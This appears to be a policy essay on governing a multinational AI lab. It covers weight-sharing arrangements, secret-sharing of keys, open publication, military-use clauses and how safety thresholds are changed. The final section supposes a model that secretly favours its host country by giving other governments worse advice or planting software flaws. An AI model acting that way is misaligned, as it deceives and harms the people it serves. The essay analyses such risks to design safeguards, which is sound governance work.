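Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* without knowing about the wartime Quebec Agreement. The act banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who disclosed secret data to give a foreign nation an advantage could go to prison for up to 20 years. The only international agreements that could override the act were treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved later, and the Quebec Agreement was neither. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored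 the act, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if senators had seen the agreement, though he may have said this to be polite.

Britain could still bargain with uranium ore. From July 1946 it received half of all new ore, more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with an arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore. In return, the partners would exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Arneson concedes that the United States was more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked, and attributes this to the 1946 act.

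*Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the US government to share certain restricted data with other nations. By then Britain was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The US and Britain did not sign a broad agreement on nuclear weapons until 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

An AI lab's founders should therefore have the host country's legislature publicly approve the agreement. They should also specify what each member gets, such as a fixed amount of service from every model the lab releases, because members can interpret vague terms differently. Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, both signed a commitment to "full and effective cooperation" but meant different things by it. Even with both precautions, a later legislature may change the law again, so the members also need practical arrangements that keep working if the host breaks the agreement.

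### What ITER shares

The 2006 agreement behind the ITER fusion reactor gives members much broader access to knowledge. Members grant each other royalty-free licences to use inventions they make for the project in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, they must license those inventions to one another on equal and non-discriminatory terms. Intelsat gave its members similar access to its inventions, according to Forethought.

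ITER's sharing rule works well for designs, because a country that receives the drawings for a superconducting magnet still needs specialised factories and years of work to make one. But a country with the chips can use a model's weights the day it receives them. The lab could copy ITER's rule for patents, scientific results and most software, but exclude the weights. It would probably also have to exclude the training code for its best models, because a well-equipped member could use that code to make its own weights.

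### Four ways to guarantee access

A full copy is only one way to protect a member from being cut off.

| Arrangement | What the member has | If the host cuts it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Usable weights | It keeps running an ageing model | The council can't control or recall the copy |
| Guaranteed service | A site on its soil, run by the lab's staff | The site keeps working, if it can run without the host | The government could seize the site |
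| Escrow | A right to a copy held by a trustee | It gets the copy after a stated event | Members may dispute whether the event happened |
| Split keys | One share of the key to an encrypted copy | It can restart the model with enough other members | No protection for a model that is already running |

With guaranteed service, the weights are on national soil, but the lab still applies the safeguards and installs the updates. A government could seize the site, but the lab's staff would see it happen, whereas a government with a full copy could break the rules unnoticed. Ten national sites still give thieves as many targets as ten copies, even if the lab guards them better. Members could instead share three sites outside the host country. If each site has the same 2% risk of theft a year, going from eleven sites to four, including the one in the host country, lowers the chance of a theft over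 five years from 67% to 33%.

Software companies already use escrow, in which a trustee keeps the source code and releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. A trustee holding an AI lab's weights should be outside the host country and should release them after an event anyone can observe, such as 30 days without service when the council has not ordered a suspension.

The length of that period matters because a release of the weights can't be undone if service later returns. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so a 14-day limit would have triggered the release five days before service returned. An interruption should therefore first entitle the member to service from another site, and to the weights only if that service also fails.

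For the example lab, three shared sites outside the host country and an encrypted backup with split keys would address most of the members' fears without giving any member a full copy of the weights.

### Seven shares out of ten

MacAskill's plan for Forethought is to encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founding members, if this is technically feasible. Nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The standard tool for such a rule is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The lab encrypts the weights with a key, then splits the key into tiny shares. Every member can store the whole encrypted file because it is useless without the key.

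Suppose first that any two of three members should be able to recover the key, and the key is 42. The lab picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 42 + 5x. The members receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off 42 at x = 0. One member alone has a single point, and lines through a single point can cross zero at any height. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

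Two thirds of the example lab's ten members is 6.67, so decryption takes seven. The lab replaces the line with a curve that needs seven points to pin down:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₆x⁶

Here k is the key, a₁ to a₆ are random numbers, and each member's share is the height of the curve at a different x. Any seven members can compute k from their shares, but six shares leave every possible key equally likely, however much computing power their holders have.

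Stealing the key is much harder than stealing one of several copies. If a spy agency had a 20% chance of stealing what any given member holds, it would have an 89% chance of getting at least one of ten full copies, but less than a 0.1% chance of getting the seven shares needed for the key. Members can also lose their shares, and if four do, nobody can ever read the backup. If each member has a 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of this is about 0.1%.

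MacAskill's draft gives the United States 52% of the votes, so the other eight founders could never outvote it on a major decision. But any six of the nine founders could decrypt the model weights, so the other eight could do it without the United States. This mismatch may be deliberate, since he proposes the encryption as a guard against an American takeover, but American negotiators would surely notice it.

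A more basic limit of split keys is that chips have to work with decrypted weights. A model with millions of users sits decrypted on thousands of chips all day, and whoever controls those machines could keep a copy. Once seven governments agree to decrypt a model, they have to trust the site's operator not to copy it.

Some chips decrypt data only inside a protected part of the processor, which makes copying harder, but a host government could take the machines apart with no time pressure. The lab could also run half of the model's layers in one country and half in another. Each token would then require a round trip across the border. If that takes 20 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds longer, which is fine for overnight research but irritating in a chat. The host would still have half the model and might be able to train a replacement for the rest.

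So split keys do little to stop a host from keeping a running model, but they are much better for recovery. If all ten members store the encrypted file and the host takes over the lab, any seven of the other nine can restart the model elsewhere. The host would still have its copy, but it would not be the only country with one.

### Whether to publish

Publishing a model's weights protects anyone with enough chips to run it from being cut off, since no government can withdraw a file that thousands of people have downloaded. *Europe and Open Source AI* draws this conclusion from the suspension of June 2026 and recommends that Europe treat open-source AI as a strategic priority. European projects are already moving that way. EUROPA, which is to build a frontier model in all 24 official EU languages, will make it openly available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual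 AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026). Published weights also let critics study a model without asking the lab for permission.

The case against publishing weights is that the lab can't correct a mistake afterwards. If someone finds a serious fault a year after the release, the faulty copies stay in use.

The harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and the gap is still a matter of months. Supporters of publication can argue that attackers will soon have the same abilities anyway, but a few months help a hospital that has to fix its network before those abilities spread. If a leading lab published its best model, there would be no gap. The average gap on general benchmarks is also a poor guide to the gap in a specific dangerous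 ability, such as helping to design a virus.

The most useful evidence on whether to publish a model's weights comes from testing the most dangerous version an attacker could make. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. It was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what other open models could do in biology. This is decent evidence that the release was reasonable, but not a guarantee, because someone may later find a better training method and the weights will still be public.

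Forethought's draft treaty sets a similar standard, though it may not be meant as a rule for publication. It defines a model as "secure" only if nobody can steal it or realistically alter it into an unsafe one. A published model could meet the second condition only if even the worst version someone could realistically make from it were harmless.

The example lab's council could therefore require, before it votes on a release, that skilled staff try to make the model dangerous and that the result be compared with the open models available on a fixed date. It could also delay publication by a year. Other open models will usually have caught up by then, so the release would add little danger, though it would also be less useful to people who want the best model available.

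### A lab founded to publish

All of this assumes that the lab keeps its weights unless the council decides otherwise. EFAI may do the opposite, since the Élysée describes it as an open lab whose work is based on open science. If its founding agreement makes publication the norm, its director will publish models routinely, and the council may instead need to approve any decision to withhold one.

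If a lab must publish its models unless its member governments vote to withhold them, requiring a supermajority makes it harder to keep a dangerous model secret. Suppose a ten-member lab needs seven votes to withhold a model. If six governments think the model is dangerous and four disagree, the lab has to publish it. But if publication needs seven votes, any four governments can keep every model secret, even though taxpayers funded the lab to be open.

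Neither rule suits every model, so the agreement should use a capability threshold to choose between them. Below the threshold, the director would publish the weights and would need a vote to withhold them for more than 90 days. This would stop a director from quietly turning an open lab into a closed one, for instance to please a company that helps fund it. Above the threshold, the lab would keep the weights unless seven governments voted to release them. Any three governments could delay any release for up to 90 days for more testing.

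Open labs also have to decide when publication starts. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes a consortium of European companies and research institutions that plans to share the tools, recipes and intermediate results of its training. A lab whose intermediate results include snapshots of the weights may publish a nearly finished model before the final tests. The threshold should therefore apply to each snapshot, and staff should test each one before uploading it.

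### What a departing member keeps

Another reason not to give members full copies of the weights is that a departing member can in practice keep its copy, whatever the agreement requires. Its government can promise to delete the weights, and inspectors can watch it wipe a disk, but nobody can prove that there is no second disk. Members would also be tempted to pay for one large training run, collect the weights and leave.

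A member that would lose everything by leaving can't credibly threaten to leave, so the others can ignore it, and it will probably demand a full copy of the weights before it joins. A reasonable compromise is to let a departing member buy service at the members' price for two years, on every model the lab finished before the member gave notice. It would also keep its licences to earlier inventions. After the two years, it would have the same access as any other non-member. The council could shorten the period for a member that had stolen weights or attacked the lab.

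The departing member should still pay what it has already promised. ITER's agreement is a good model. It allows members other than the host to withdraw once it has been in force for ten years, but they still owe their share of the construction costs.

The lab also has to replace the key after each departure, because if four of the ten members left with their shares, the remaining six could not decrypt the backup. It should encrypt the weights with a new key, split that key among the remaining members and recalculate the threshold, which for nine members is six. The members should also delete the old encrypted files, because seven old shares would still open them.

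Losing the host country would be more disruptive than losing any other member, since the host would keep the buildings, the chips and probably a running copy of every model. The other members can't prevent that by contract, but they can prepare for it by storing the encrypted weights and a copy of the training code in at least two other countries and practising a restart there once a year.

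## Military use and peaceful-purposes clauses

A government with its own copy of a model can give it to the army without telling anyone, and a government that uses the lab's service can let military officers log in. Some founding governments will want military use, because their armed forces will get AI from somewhere anyway, while others may have promised voters a civilian lab. The Quebec Agreement limited the use of one weapon, but later joint projects have mostly relied on the vaguer phrase "peaceful purposes".

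### What the clauses bind

A peaceful-purposes clause can restrict the organisation's own work, how others use its product, or both. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the strictest wording. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* states that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". This restricts only CERN's own work. CERN must make its results generally available, so armies can use them as freely as universities can. The member states gave up little, since they could still do weapons research at home.

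The founders of the European Space Agency (ESA) wanted a European space programme "for exclusively peaceful purposes", according to the convention text published by the United Nations. The clause covers what members do together through ESA, but not satellites a member builds by itself.

Inmarsat began in 1979 as an intergovernmental organisation that provided satellite communications to ships. Its convention required it to act exclusively for peaceful purposes, and its lawyers applied this to customers too. Private companies now provide the service, but the current convention (IMSO, 2024) places the duty on the intergovernmental body that oversees them. The companies have to follow it only if a licence or contract includes it. Similarly, if an AI lab with a peaceful-purposes duty hired a company to build or sell its models, that company would have to follow the duty only if a licence or contract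 included it.

The International Space Station agreement, which Justice Canada publishes, describes a civil station "for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law". That phrase covers the partners' joint work and their use of the station. But under Article 9, the partner that supplies an element, such as a laboratory module, decides whether a planned use of that element is peaceful.

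ITER's clause is the broadest. The organisation and its members may use technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to anyone else for weapons. Members may still use technology they developed independently for any purpose. For an AI lab, that exception would be a large loophole, because a member could distil the lab's model and claim to have developed the result independently. The lab's clause should therefore cover any model made from the lab's weights or outputs.

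### Two readings of "peaceful"

"Peaceful" can mean non-military, which excludes armed forces even from harmless activities, or non-aggressive, which allows defensive military work. Nearly every government describes its own forces as defensive, so the second reading excludes very little. The choice of reading therefore decides most cases, regardless of their facts.

Inmarsat moved from something close to the first reading towards the second, although the words of its treaty stayed the same. Auckenthaler (1995), Inmarsat's general counsel, describes the change in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat*. Originally, a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress calls, safety and other humanitarian purposes. By 1995 Inmarsat also allowed forces acting under the United Nations Security Council to use it, even in combat, so permission had come to depend on who authorised the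 fighting.

Reinterpretation was also much faster than amendment. One set of changes to Inmarsat's convention had taken four years to ratify, and another was still unratified after more than six. Defending a different decision, the creation of a commercial affiliate, Auckenthaler argued that the founders' early intentions should not override the current members' political will. That principle is reasonable for a telephone service but less reassuring to a country that joined an AI lab because of its peaceful-purposes clause.

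ESA told Parsonson, in *Europe in Space*, that its peaceful-purposes clause prohibits only aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace, and that it and its members have always read the clause this way. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer Parsonson interviewed, considers this reading sound, but says that ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years and changed course at least 20 years ago.

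ESA's members have backed the change with funding. At their meeting in November 2025, they pledged about €167 million for an Earth observation programme meant to strengthen European security and crisis response, more than the €100 million requested. Human and robotic exploration, which has little military use, received just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion requested. In January 2026, ESA appointed the head of a new directorate whose tasks include developing space systems for security and defence.

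None of this shows that ESA broke its convention. The states that wrote the rule also fund the programmes and interpret the rule, so it can hardly restrain them when they agree. An AI lab's members would be in the same position. If they want a limit to last through political change, they have to define it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, bans military measures such as bases and weapons tests but allows military personnel and equipment to support scientific research.

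### Why a model is harder than a satellite

A communications satellite only carries signals, and its operator can decide which terminals to serve without understanding the calls. With the same weights, an AI model can translate a letter, plan fuel deliveries, find a flaw in software and pick a building to bomb.

Requests may not reveal their purpose. A road engineer and an officer planning an air strike might both ask, "Which of these bridges carries the most traffic?" A staff officer can also split one military task into twenty questions that look civilian. A clause that depends on purpose therefore needs a second trigger, and the user's identity is the easiest to check.

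The example lab could try the following clause:

- An armed force, an intelligence service, or a contractor working for either may use the lab's models only for purposes that the council has approved.
- Medical care and the protection of civilian services have standing approval.
- Nobody may use a model to select targets for attack, or to enter or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission.

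The table compares it with the two readings of "peaceful".

| Use | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army hospital | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Defence of a power grid | Allowed for the operator, banned for the army | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intelligence analysis | Banned for military agencies | Allowed, unless it supports aggression | Needs a vote |
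| Offensive cyber operations | Banned for armed forces | Allowed in self-defence | Banned |
| Target selection | Banned | Allowed in self-defence | Banned |

An army hospital is the easiest case, but even its work can overlap with military planning. A request to plan beds for 400 casualties next Thursday, for example, is both medical work and part of planning an offensive. The approval should cover the hospital's patient care but not the general staff's casualty forecasts.

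Defending a power grid means looking for flaws in its control software, and those flaws could also be used to attack an enemy's grid that runs the same software. The lab could require users to report each flaw to the manufacturer within 30 days. Once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw everywhere, it is of little use for an attack.

Intelligence analysis needs a council vote because a translated phone call can be used to warn a city of an attack or to target the caller with a missile. The council could approve specific outputs, such as translations and summaries, and forbid their use for targeting or against another member. But nobody outside the intelligence agency could trace how it used a translation, so the council would largely have to trust the agency to obey these limits.

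The draft's rule on offensive cyber operations is clear but strict. If hackers attack a hospital from a rented server abroad, the victim would see shutting down that server as defence, but the draft forbids it unless the server's owner agrees. Under the non-military reading, a civilian spy agency would arguably be allowed to carry out the same operation, which seems the wrong distinction to make.

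The ban on target selection must cover ranking targets as well as choosing them. Otherwise, a model could rank 500 sites by importance and leave an officer to approve the top 20. Requiring a human decision would not be enough, because if a model proposed 300 targets a day, one officer checking them in an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds for each.

### What the United States and China said

That weakness matters because human involvement is the principle the largest military powers have come closest to agreeing on. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese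 account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" and that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

Taking part in a decision is different from controlling it. The officer with 96 seconds per target takes part in every decision but may control few of them. The statements suggest that a rule about human control would be easier to negotiate than a ban on target selection. A founding agreement that used such a rule would have to specify what the two presidents left out, such as who decides, what evidence that person sees and how long they have.

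### When the supplier and the state disagree

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fought over two limits on military use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security users, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the draft clause above. They already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

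In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

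Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with up to six months for departments that needed time to replace it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. In March his department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though she accepted that the department could choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's views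 on regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The rulings also emphasise different technical facts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see the department's requests, and could not change or switch off a model once the department had it, so the two limits were only contractual. The appeals court's majority worried that restrictions trained into the model could make it stop in the middle of an operation. Both concerns can be valid, because a customer can breach a contractual limit without the supplier finding out, and a model with built-in limits can refuse a task when soldiers depend on it. A lab that builds in refusals should let the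 armed forces test them thoroughly before relying on the model.

Exceptions to the limits also caused trouble. A senior official, Emil Michael, said that under one of Anthropic's offers, the department would have had to call the company in real time to get one. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider role in operations. But if Michael's account is right, a military would understandably object to that arrangement, and a council of ten governments would respond more slowly than a company. The lab should settle its limits before it supplies a model and offer no exceptions during operations.

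The dispute is imperfect evidence about a multinational lab, because the department objected mainly to a private company setting the limits, and a member government would have helped write the lab's limits. The American demand for "all lawful uses" might be compatible with a treaty limit if the treaty became part of American law, because uses that broke the limit would then be unlawful. But the administration was willing to do far more to punish a domestic company than cancel its contract, and a lab on American soil would be exposed to similar pressure.

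### Four ways to write the clause

The lab could adopt a flat ban on serving armed forces, defence ministries and their contractors. This is the clearest rule, although it is ambiguous for customers such as a shipyard that builds both ferries and frigates. Inspectors can check compliance against the list of accounts. The ban stops working if the lab publishes its model weights or gives members copies. A country with a strong military would be reluctant to help pay for an excellent model and then buy a worse one for its own army. It might accept the CERN version, in which the lab does no military work but members may use whatever it releases.

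**A list of banned uses** is clear only if its definitions are. For example, "lethal autonomous warfare" may or may not cover a system that shoots down drones with no one aboard. A list is also hard to enforce, because the lab has to know what users are doing. Elon Musk, the founder of the satellite internet service Starlink, says its terms do not allow offensive military use, yet Parsonson notes that Ukrainian forces have used it extensively, including for drone operations. Strong military powers would find a short list easier to accept than a flat ban, though the American department rejected a list of two banned uses.

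The council could approve military uses case by case, judging each on the evidence, so the rules would not have to foresee every use. But nobody would know in advance whether a use would be approved, and the lab would still have to check that the user kept to the approved purpose. In the example lab, any four governments could deny a model to a member at war, after that member had revealed its plans to all nine others. No serious military would depend on a model on those terms. It would help if the council approved categories of use for several years and gave six months' notice before withdrawing an approval, the same period that Trump allowed for replacing Claude.

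**Each member judges for itself.** Under the space station's rule, it is clear who decides, and there is almost nothing to enforce. States with strong militaries would join readily, but the other members would share the consequences of any member's military use. Parsonson describes a Hezbollah missile strike on a commercial ground station in Israel owned by SES, a Luxembourg company. Hezbollah reportedly called the station a military communications site. If one member used the lab's models to choose targets, its enemies might treat a data centre in another member state as a military target.

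The draft clause combines the second and third designs, and the user's identity triggers it. This is probably the best compromise for the example lab, but one or two military powers might stay out because of the ban on target selection. If the lab could not do without their money and chips, the founders could replace that ban with a detailed rule on human control and keep the rest of the clause. The founders should also require seven recorded votes for any new interpretation of the clause, so that practice alone cannot change its meaning, as it did at Inmarsat.

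## Changing the safety policy and its thresholds

Several of the votes described so far depend on thresholds in the safety policy, which are easy to change. Suppose the council votes on any model that breaks into the test network in more than a fifth of attempts. If the director can raise that threshold to half, the governments lose most of those votes, even though no one has refused them a vote.

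Requiring a vote for every edit, by contrast, would delay corrections. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A council that met quarterly would have convened only once or twice in that time, and the lab would have worked under definitions its own staff knew to be wrong.

### How companies change their policies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who carries out the safety policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version, with a log of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

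At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Changes to OpenAI's safety framework appear to go through the same process. Google DeepMind's framework gives internal councils a role in responding when a model crosses a threshold, but it does not appear to specify who must approve changes to it. No government has a vote on these decisions at any of the three labs.

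OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The two limits are not fully comparable, because the old scale graded the risk left after safeguards and the new one grades what the model can do before them. Changing the scale in this way makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a limit has moved.

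The new framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them.

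Anthropic made the most disputed change in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, and Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now keeps some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and presents the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

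Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic also said that a company might be unable to build some of the strongest security measures without government help.

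According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI took a milder view, preferring an honest policy to a pledge that the company would not keep. An escape clause in a footnote had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, though the company had let people believe that the pledge was binding. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a pause.

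Both companies have since slowed down without a pledge requiring it. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Without a pledge, however, outsiders could not have counted on either pause.

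A multinational lab would face the same competitors, and its governments might reasonably decide that stopping alone would do more harm than good. The council should make that decision because it is a judgement about risk and national power. If a clause loosened safeguards automatically when a rival loosened its own, the decision would already have been made, and applying it would depend on how the director interpreted the rival's actions.

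### What the law requires when a framework changes

European and Californian rules make companies explain changes to their safety frameworks. Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory must record how and why it updated its framework, with a version number and a date, and give the Commission's AI Office the full text within five business days. The signatory must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

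California's SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer breaks its framework, but the developer can lower a standard, publish its reasons and then comply with the lower one.

Companies may also have more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets these laws, while its main Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A founding agreement should therefore cover every document that sets a threshold or a required safeguard, whatever its title. Otherwise the director could move an inconvenient rule from the safety policy to an engineering manual and edit it there.

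### How treaties update technical limits

Governments have faced this problem before when regulating chemicals and ships. Three treaties allow technical changes without requiring every member country to ratify a new text.

| Route | What it can change | Consent needed | Time | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Size and timing of cuts in chemicals already listed | Consensus or, failing that, two thirds, including majorities of both developing and developed countries | Six months' notice, then six months after formal notification | Every party |
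| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change | The lists of chemicals and most inspection details | Recommendation by the executive council and no objection within 90 days | Up to about 14 months | Every party |
| Safety of Life at Sea convention, tacit acceptance | Most technical rules for ships | Two thirds in committee, then too few objections to block it | At least 18 months after circulation | Every party that has not objected |

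The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how much time such a route can save. At a meeting in London in June 1990, its parties used an adjustment to turn a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out. They also added new chemicals, which required an amendment that countries had to ratify. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992.

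Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the executive council has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it. If no country objects to a favourable recommendation in the next 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces its approval. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. This procedure does not cover the rules on challenge inspections, which a country can demand at short notice on another's territory. The drafters evidently thought governments would care too much about those rules to let them change as a technicality.

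Governments adopted tacit acceptance for shipping rules because the old method had failed. Changes to the 1960 convention took effect only if two thirds of the parties actively accepted them, and none of the changes adopted between 1966 and 1973 met that threshold. Under the 1974 convention, silence counts as acceptance. A change fails only if more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

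An AI lab can usefully copy the practice of deciding in advance which parts of the text can be changed quickly and which cannot. It can't copy the periods, since even the quickest route takes most of a year, or the shipping opt-out, since ten governments cannot apply ten different thresholds to one training run.

### Three layers

The example lab could divide its safety policy as follows:

1. Principles: which risks the lab measures, what it must do when a model crosses a threshold, and how the policy itself changes. Only the council can change these, by seven of ten votes at a meeting, with the text circulated 60 days earlier.
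2. Numbers: the compute threshold, the pass marks on tests and similar limits. The expert panel gives a written opinion within 14 days, and the governments then have 14 days to vote in writing. A change still needs seven votes.
3. Test methods: the tasks, software and procedures that staff use to measure a model. The director can change these after 21 days' notice to the panel and the governments.

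A simple majority should not be able to change the numerical thresholds, because it could then avoid the votes they trigger. If a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP needs seven votes and has only six, the same six governments could raise the threshold to 10²⁷ and let the run go ahead without approval. Forethought's draft treaty has a similar gap. A supermajority must agree the project's scaling policy, but the list of major decisions omits changes to the compute threshold for members' own runs, so the United States could apparently raise it alone. The second layer should therefore use a faster procedure but require the same majority.

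The choice of which risks the policy covers belongs in the first layer because it can matter more than any numerical threshold. GovAI noted that Anthropic's February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. Anthropic still restricted Mythos two months later because of its hacking capabilities, but a council that voted only when the policy triggered a vote might not have voted on the restriction.

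Test methods have to change too often to put each change to a vote. Anthropic originally had its board approve them in advance, but ended this in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed so frequently.

### Tighten alone, loosen only with consent

Within the second layer, the director should be able to tighten a limit immediately, without waiting for the written policy to be revised, but need a vote to loosen it. OpenAI's experience in August supports this. An unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and another showed signs of reaching the company's critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its practices before it finished rewriting its safety framework. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the changes, according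 to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

However, a strict one-way rule could discourage caution. A director who tightens a limit based on weak evidence, and then needs seven votes to undo the change, will hesitate to tighten the next one. The director should therefore be free to return to the last level the council approved, but not to loosen the limit any further.

A director could also take power by tightening the safety policy. In a lab that must publish models below a capability threshold, the director could lower the threshold until no model had to be published. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers a remedy by limiting emergency changes, including changes to compute thresholds, to 30 days. After that, its executive council has 24 hours to seek consensus before the matter goes to a majority vote. For the example lab, a 120-day limit would be better,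 because a regular council meeting always falls within that period.

The harder problem is recognising when a lab has loosened its policy. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its "ASL-3" security standard covered theft by fewer kinds of insider. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that theft by the few employees capable of it contributed little to the risks the standard addressed. That may be right, but Anthropic first applied the standard to a model that same month, so the footnote changed what the model's security had to achieve.

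A new test can loosen a limit even if nobody touches the policy. Suppose the example lab's policy requires a vote if a model breaks into the test network in more than 20% of trials, and the test manual gives the model ten tries per trial. A new model succeeds on 5% of tries. If the tries are independent, its score is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

and the council votes. The director then proposes to save chips by allowing one try per trial. The same model now scores 5%, and there is no vote. Under the old manual, any model that succeeded on more than 2.2% of tries crossed the limit. Under the new one it has to succeed on more than 20%, about nine times as many, although the policy still gives the limit as 20%.

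The director may have no bad intentions. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best, and that it had replaced its autonomy tests without updating the policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Running both tests on the lab's existing models may not reveal that the limit has been loosened. If those models succeed on 0.5% and 1% of tries, they score 5% and 10% on the old test and 0.5% and 1% on the new one. All four scores are below the 20% limit, so the loosening could go unnoticed until a better model arrives. The notice should instead include the score on the new test that corresponds to the old limit, here 2.2%. If the director proposes that figure, the limit is no looser and the panel can confirm it within the 21 days. Any higher figure loosens the limit and needs seven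 votes.

Often no formula will convert one score into another, for instance when staff replace the whole network. Staff can then run both tests on a range of models and snapshots, including some that score above the old limit, and estimate which score on the new test corresponds to that limit. If the panel finds the estimate too uncertain, the old test should stay in use alongside the new one, and crossing either limit should require a vote. Any three governments should also be able to move a change of method to the second layer.

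### The document that sets a model's values

The model spec, which describes how a model should behave (Anthropic calls its version a constitution), needs similar rules. An edit to it can shift power between governments more than a tenfold change in a compute threshold, though companies treat these documents mostly as product design. For example, a model that secretly favours the host country could give the other nine governments worse advice or leave a flaw in the software it writes for them.

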